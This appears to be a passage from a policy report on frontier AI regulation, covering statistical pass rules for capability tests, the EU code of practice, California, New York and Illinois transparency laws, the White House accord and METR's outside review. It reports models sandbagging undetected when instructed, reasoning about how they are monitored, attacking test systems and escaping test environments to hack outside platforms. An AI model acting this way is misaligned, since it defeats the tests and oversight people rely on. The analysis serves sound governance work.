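The model fails by 2.6 points, so it needs the safeguards. The two rules give opposite answers even though they use the same threshold and the same test. A standard that does not specify which rule applies is therefore not predictable, however precisely it defines the capability.

A third rule could put the burden of proof on the regulator and require safeguards only if testers were 95% confident that the model was above 50. A model would then need to score at least 56.6 before safeguards were required. For scores between 43.4 and 56.6, the decision depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

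The next table shows how often models with different true abilities would not trigger the safeguards under the first two rules, if the errors are normally distributed.

| True ability | Passes if the score is below 50 | Passes if the score is 43.4 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 80% |
| 46 | 84% | 26% |
| 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 54 | 16% | less than 1% |

The strict rule rarely lets a dangerous model through, but it also imposes safeguards on about three quarters of models whose true ability is 46. That trade-off is reasonable if the safeguard is a filter and the harm is an epidemic, but not if the safeguard is a six-month delay and the harm is modest. A regulator could set and publish a different confidence level for each danger.

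Developers can reduce unnecessary failures by testing models on more tasks. With four times as many independent tasks, the standard error falls to 2 and the pass mark rises to 46.7, so a model that scores 46 now passes. The rule must also limit repeat tests, because a model whose true ability is exactly 50 has a 5% chance of passing the strict rule on one try but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five.

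In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have tended to be cautious, as with Astra and Fable 5.1. OpenAI writes that it has also treated other models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. But neither company has set a required level of confidence. OpenAI makes its final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

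Judgement is useful because, under a mechanical rule, a broken test would count even if an expert had noticed the fault. A standard can allow for this by letting testers depart from the rule only if they give their reasons in writing. The developer would then know before the test how the rule would normally apply.

### What the tests miss

A standard error covers only random variation, so it doesn't show whether a test consistently measures the wrong thing. Testers in 2026 have found several reasons to think that their tests sometimes do.

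Testers may fail to bring out all of a model's abilities. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing versions that seldom refuse dangerous requests, with the best available tools and settings, but it still treats each result as a lower bound. METR found that only seven of the twelve company frameworks include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities. If better tools could later add 5 points to a model's score, a cautious regulator would lower the pass mark in the example from 43.4 to 38.4. Nobody knows the right allowance for a model that has just finished training, but a standard can at least include one, which can be revised as users find new methods.

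Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test was more trustworthy, but it was small. A model that solved half of 20 independent tasks would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, far too large for a close decision. OpenAI also had evidence from experts, who had watched Astra build complete attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

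Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI placed models in a simulated environment with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The difference may reflect a large improvement, but Astra sometimes reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

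The same problem could affect tests of ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model did so without being detected. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so this doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord. If a model did, more testing would not help, because a model with a true ability of 54 could score 43 every time, and each extra task would make the testers more confident in the wrong number. Under OpenAI's framework, testers in this situation should either find a method that overcomes the deception or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

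Other thresholds depend on forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for AI research counts as crossed if the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the normal rate. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. It said it based this decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that one day earlier, the company had published a test report concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

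The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Acting on an expectation also makes sense when safeguards take a long time to build. A company that waited until it had observed a doubling for a year would start its security work a year late. Google's acceleration threshold has this drawback, since it applies only once AI has sped up progress.

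But a forecast is a weak basis for a legal duty. Honest companies with the same data could disagree about next year's progress, and a company facing costly obligations would have a reason to predict slower progress. Outsiders also struggle to check such judgements. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its own finding of very low risk in February. A common standard could use forecasts to decide when a developer must start preparing safeguards, and measured results to decide when it must have them in place.

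### What the European code leaves to developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns much of this procedure into commitments. A developer that signs its Safety and Security chapter agrees to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The developer then defines risk tiers for each. According to the text METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

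The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must send the EU's AI Office a model report with its results and reasoning before it puts the model on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release.

The code affects which risks developers cover. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but it had to include manipulation in the document it wrote for the code. The public version doesn't set out any levels for that risk. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better protection than testing beforehand.

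The code has changed less for the other risks. OpenAI's second and third tiers for biological weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds of its voluntary framework almost word for word. Its highest tier for cyberattack is also the old Critical threshold, which Astra has since reached. Because a signatory needs at least one tier above the one its model has reached, OpenAI would have to add a fourth. It would write that tier itself, when it already had a commercial interest in where the threshold was set.

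Under the code, each company decides how many tiers to have, where to set them, which tests to use, how large the safety margin should be and how much risk to accept. In the example with a score of 46, a company with a margin of 2 points would release the model and one with a margin of 6.6 would not, and both could argue that their margin was appropriate. The AI Office can dispute a company's reasoning, and its objections might eventually produce common thresholds. Until then, signatories must document their decisions without a common threshold for which models they may release.

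### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, objects to developers deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set hazard levels for AI, together with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would attach safeguards to each level, test the levels against real incidents and publish everything within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

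The proposal names two safety systems as models. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which depend on how dangerous a microbe is, how it spreads and what the staff do with it. In both systems, an operator and its competitors can look up the required protections before they build anything.

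Biosafety levels are also a useful model for AI because they apply to activities as well as microbes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American laboratories could run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. A hazard scale for AI could likewise require weaker safeguards when a developer offers a model with its hacking abilities blocked, and stronger ones when the developer gives vetted users the same model without the blocks.

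The nuclear comparison is weaker. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the amount does not grow afterwards. A model's abilities are uncertain when the developer releases it and can increase later, for example when someone connects it to new software. The hazard a model adds also depends on which other models exist, whereas a vial of smallpox is just as dangerous if another laboratory has one. A scale for AI would therefore need regular updates, and the older scales offer little guidance on how to make them.

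Both older systems also rely mainly on keeping dangerous material inside a building. This approach works well for protecting weights against theft and for isolating a model during tests. It is less useful for a release, in which the developer gives the public access to the model and relies on filters, refusals and monitoring to prevent harm.

Judging by Anthropic's experience, six months is probably too short to write a complete scale. The company modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, but after two and a half years it stopped basing its recommendations on the AI levels because it could not say in enough detail what each future level would require. Government agencies might know more than Anthropic about weapons, but they would know less about the next generation of models.

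Companies may already have enough experience with thresholds and safeguards to support a partial common standard. They define the lower biological threshold in similar terms and know a good deal about the safeguards it needs. OpenAI has written cyber thresholds that a government could adapt, and has now tried out protections for the highest of them. Agencies could publish levels for these two dangers first, with a separate scale for each, since a model can be strong at hacking and mediocre at biology. For AI research, companies disagree even on whether progress must double or quintuple to reach the threshold. Agencies would do better to start there with an alert threshold and a duty to report, then require safeguards once they have measurements to base them on.

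## Whom the transparency laws cover and what they require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish and report safety information, but none of the three sets capability thresholds. California was first, passing SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some of its main duties do not apply until 2028.

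### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, the same figure as in the 2023 executive order. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its parent and sister companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and the fines apply only to them.

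New York and Illinois use the same two numbers. New York's appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. The original version identified large developers by computing power and set maximum fines ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's numbers appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

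A company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that slightly retrains a downloaded open frontier model, perhaps to remove its refusals, is probably exempt too. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition lacks that wording, so the exemption is less clear there.

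Three invented companies that operate in all three states show how the thresholds work:

- Alder trained its largest model with 4 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $3 billion last year.
- Birch is a laboratory that lives on investors' money. It used 3 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year on research, but its revenue was only $40 million.
- Cedar had revenue of $5 billion and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It found a more efficient way to train, so its model matches Alder's after only 6 × 10^25 operations.

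| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | Large developer: all duties | Large developer: all duties from 2027 | Large developer: registration, release reports and incident reports from 2027, framework and outside audits from 2028 |
| **Birch** | Frontier developer: basic release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Frontier developer: basic release reports and incident reports from 2027 | Frontier developer: same duties as in California, from 2027 |
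| **Cedar** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Illinois act sets no separate start date for release reports, so that requirement appears to take effect in 2027 with the rest of the law. Birch would become a large developer if a company with $600 million in revenue took control of it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises concerns about results like Cedar's exemption. Computing power was a reasonable guide to ability when developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones. In September 2024, however, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a different kind of training and from spending more computing time on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.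 As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

Officials would also have to settle what counts as training. They would have to decide whether a developer counts repeated work twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether it includes the computing power that an older model used to write training data for the new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that states could answer them differently, so the same model would be a frontier model in one state and not in another. Developers could also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then spend their time auditing training records.

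They propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies, as American law already does with banks and insurers. Coverage could depend on yearly spending on AI research or computing power. If the cut-off were $1 billion in research spending, a figure invented here, the law would cover Alder, Birch and Cedar. Regulators could then look at everything a company does that might create serious risks, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

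The state laws' revenue test applies to the company, but only after one of its models has passed the computing test. A large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. Alder could therefore release a small model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was very good at hacking, without mentioning it in its framework or publishing a release report.

Spending on AI research is a better measure than revenue of what a company is trying to build, since revenue mostly shows whether the company can afford the paperwork. But spending is also imperfect. A small team with a cheap method would escape the law, and a carmaker with a large self-driving programme might be covered unless legislators defined AI research carefully.

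When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider predictability, meaning whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them.

### From the framework to the release

A large developer first has to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. California and Illinois require the company to describe its approach to each subject, while New York requires it to do so "in detail". The company must review the framework every year.

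If Alder makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Read literally, this rule would let Alder weaken a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. Alder would still have to summarise its risk assessments by the day of the release, so an attentive reader might notice the change earlier.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Neither law requires officials to examine the model before they accept the statement, as a licensing system might. A company that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day.

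Developers must also follow the framework. Its commitments are legally binding, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

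The fines alone are too small to discourage a deliberate breach. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer whose new model would earn $100 million in its first week could break its own framework to release a week early, pay the largest fine and still keep most of that money. However, none of the laws specifies how to count violations, so an attorney general might multiply the fine, for instance by treating each skipped test as a separate violation. A public lawsuit would also hurt a company that sells to banks and hospitals.

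The penalties may also be too small to make a company disclose something damaging. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses this problem in laws on training data. A developer that discloses its data may expose itself to copyright or privacy claims, so it may reasonably prefer the smaller risk of a penalty for not disclosing. A developer with an alarming test result faces a similar choice if victims could later use the result against it in court.

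Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day of a release. For a company like Birch, the report contains little more than contact details, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in the system card it would publish anyway. The developer may black out trade secrets or information that could endanger security, but it must explain the type of redaction and keep the full text for five years.

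None of the laws requires the company to wait between publishing the report and releasing the model. Officials and the public may therefore first read about a dangerous capability when customers are already using the model.

### Reporting incidents

All frontier developers, including small ones, must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
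- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

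| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for a critical safety incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Maximum fine for a large developer** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
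| **First public summary of incidents** | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose Alder has good reason to believe on 1 March, based on its logs, that a model has deceived its monitors in this way, and its investigators confirm it on 10 March. The report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, it would be due by 25 March if "discovering" the incident means confirming it.

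Most of the serious incidents of 2026 may have fallen outside the definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception might apply, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI could argue that the exception for tests applied. The European code of practice is broader. Kodama and Chen report that its signatories have five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

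This is a significant gap in laws meant to provide early warning. Officials can learn almost as much from a near miss as from a disaster, and near misses are much more common. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A state report that accompanied the announcement recommended wider incident reporting.

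### Protecting employees who report problems

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company may not punish them for this or forbid it in a contract. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

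If an employee sues in California and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. A programmer who improves a model's coding ability, for example, is probably not covered. California's general employment law fills part of the gap because, according to Kodama and Chen, it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a law. The programmer could report that the company had lied about a test. But a programmer who thinks the company's published threshold is dangerously high has no violation to report, since SB 53 lets the company choose the threshold.

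### How disclosure protects the public

A disclosure law can make developers more careful even though it doesn't require any level of safety. If Alder's framework promises outside testing before each release and Alder skips it, California can sue. Employees who want to delay a launch can also point to a legal duty.

Companies may try to limit what they have promised. OpenAI keeps its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it wrote for California and Europe. Only the second appears to be binding under SB 53, but the attorney general could argue that both are, because the law defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

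Disclosure also lets customers, journalists and rival developers compare companies. The laws make this easier by giving everyone the same definition of catastrophic harm, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the figures from that definition. The laws also exclude information a model provides if people can easily find it elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as "elsewhere". A developer therefore can't call a dangerous answer harmless merely because a rival's chatbot would give it too.

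Regulators need evidence before they can write good standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The case for starting with transparency is stronger for automated AI research than for biological weapons, where companies already use similar thresholds.

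All these benefits depend on the disclosures being true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check them and would have to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly audits by outsiders, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

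### What the laws leave open

Even an honest report may describe a dangerous release. Suppose Alder and a rival train equally capable models. Alder's framework requires safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, while the rival's requires them only once a model can replace a world expert. If both models can help novices but not replace experts, the rival may release its model without the safeguards and still comply with all three laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

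*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026) points out that no California law sets a standard that a model must meet before release. Developers can therefore predict what they must publish and when, but not whether they will be allowed to release a model, and compliance does not protect them if federal officials object. SB 53 was already in force when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, but Anthropic could not have learned from any state filing whether a narrow jailbreak was grounds for withdrawal.

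California may change this. A report Newsom released on 18 November 2026 recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also recommends independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Its expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who had studied cooperation between AI developers in 2019. The recommendations are not yet binding, and the state would still have to define a threshold.

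### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and a dozen others, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. In the year after the law passed, risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and his co-authors see this as a reason to act, but warn that hasty rules could lock in policies that don't work. They think SB 53 addresses both concerns by trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials a way to check the companies' statements and collect evidence for later rules.

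How well this works depends on decisions California is still making, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. If the state accepts a framework that only names its tests, outsiders can't easily compare it with one that also gives pass marks. New York has a firmer basis for demanding pass marks because its act includes the words "in detail".

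Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step and expect other laws to follow. Several contributors have since taken related jobs, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. The study benefits from their practical knowledge, but readers may want to keep those jobs in mind when weighing its recommendations to trust companies.

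Developers publish their frameworks and release reports on their websites, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will combine them and leave out company names, so readers will be able to learn whether incidents are becoming more common but not which developer has the most.

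### Models that stay inside the company

All three laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a release report on a model that only its own staff use. Such a model can still escape a test environment or speed up the development of more dangerous successors, and thieves can steal its weights.

The laws require a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that the model will evade human oversight. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement to do so in New York and Illinois.

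Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace of AI development. A company could start using a much stronger model the day after it sent in a summary, and officials might not hear about it until the next quarter. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August, and the public knew because the company chose to announce it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish some of this information, which they could take from the confidential summaries with little extra work. The paper concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. It predicts that this will be uncommon because each report leaves a written record that regulators can use if the company's statements prove false. It is reasonable to hope that such a record will deter outright lies, but it is less useful against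 honest overconfidence, and regulators would use it too late if the first proof of an error were a disaster.

These rules could soon matter much more. In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control even in tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, offer narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training stronger models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

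If the companies keep their strongest models for internal use, their public reports will describe only weaker models, and the most important information will be in the confidential summaries. California's November recommendations would help, since they call for independent testing during training as well as before release. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors.

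A company like Birch would have to disclose even less. With revenue of $40 million, it would not need a framework or have to send quarterly summaries, and it would not have to publish a release report unless it released its model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the laws set no fine for small developers that fail to do so. Under a spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, Birch would be fully regulated while its model was still in training.

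## Checking compliance and limiting the power to block a release

A developer can plan around a published threshold only if it also knows who will check its model, how long the check will take, and what the checker can do about a bad result. These details also matter to the public, because a company that checks its own work has a reason to interpret borderline results in its favour. In June 2026, the US government could stop a release but had published no procedure for doing so. California has a procedure for collecting safety reports but no systematic way to verify them.

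### Four ways to check a developer

Government staff or licensed private auditors can test each model, or examiners can work permanently inside the company. Alternatively, developers can certify their own compliance and face penalties later if they were wrong.

| | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testing** | Weeks, or longer if the agency lacks staff | Strong on weapons and classified threats, weaker on the newest models | No client to please, but open to political pressure | Backlogs and unexplained decisions |
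| **Licensed private auditors** | Weeks, and they can hire as demand grows | Can match industry salaries, but few exist | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Auditors win clients by being lenient |
| **Examiners inside the company** | Fast, because they already know the systems | Deep knowledge of one company | Strong at first, weaker as they befriend the staff | Examiners see a problem and don't press it |
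| **Self-certification with later penalties** | Immediate | The developer knows its model best | None before the release | The harm comes before the penalty |

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards before selling them. The regulator tests some cars later and can order a recall. This works well when each failure is small and the maker can repair the product, but badly when a product behaves differently during tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. The company admitted this in 2015, after university researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. An AI model might behave differently during tests even if its developer did not intend it to, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

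The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Resident inspectors don't have to relearn a company's systems for each new product. At an AI company, they could also monitor models that only the staff use, which the state laws barely cover. But inspectors can find a problem without getting it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses at the bank but had not made it correct them quickly enough.

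A sensible law would probably combine these designs. Self-certification is enough for a model that scores far below every threshold. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon needs an outside check before release, because fining the developer afterward wouldn't reverse an epidemic.

### What government testers can do now

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

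The agreements don't give the center power to approve or stop a release. Even a good test result gives a developer little certainty, because another office can disregard it. The center's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, but the department they work for restricted the model three days after its launch.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $500 million, or about 500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

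A developer doesn't have to wait for approval before a release, so these powers don't amount to a licence. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Act itself sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation, so an investigation could last for most of a model's commercial life.

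The Commission may soon make its first real use of the powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

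Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. If they are right, European officials can act on a released model that misbehaves slightly but not on an unreleased one that breaks into another company's computers. Companies would find it harder to claim the exemption for tests of a model that customers were already using. Developers would learn more from an early ruling on this than from another round of guidance.

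### The White House accord

President Trump chose to have the companies arrange their own checks. On 29 September, he and six of their leaders signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, is not on the list.

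The companies promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
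4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

Outside auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In practice, the company decides what is intended, so if its threshold for biological weapons is far too high, an auditor can still truthfully report that every control works. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers obliges the company to publish their findings or send them to the government.

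The board committee could still be useful. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, people who give such warnings could take them to directors who don't run the company, and those directors could not easily claim later that they hadn't been told.

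Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories left open whether a law should follow and agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. They already disagree about how much they have settled. Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered.

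Companies had already agreed to internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They meant those commitments to last until regulation replaced them. Three years later, that regulation is still not in place, though the companies have added auditors and a board committee.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

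METR's work at Anthropic is the best available example of what an outside evaluator can do without legal powers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

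METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, the increase was 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

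Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't see the best evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other developers. That is a commercial reason but also a respectable safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the risk under study.

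METR had negotiated an important protection, the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Companies don't always remove so much. METR reported no important removals from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, beyond those it noted in the text.

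A second review, published the same day, shows why outsiders need to see private documents. In its public August report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

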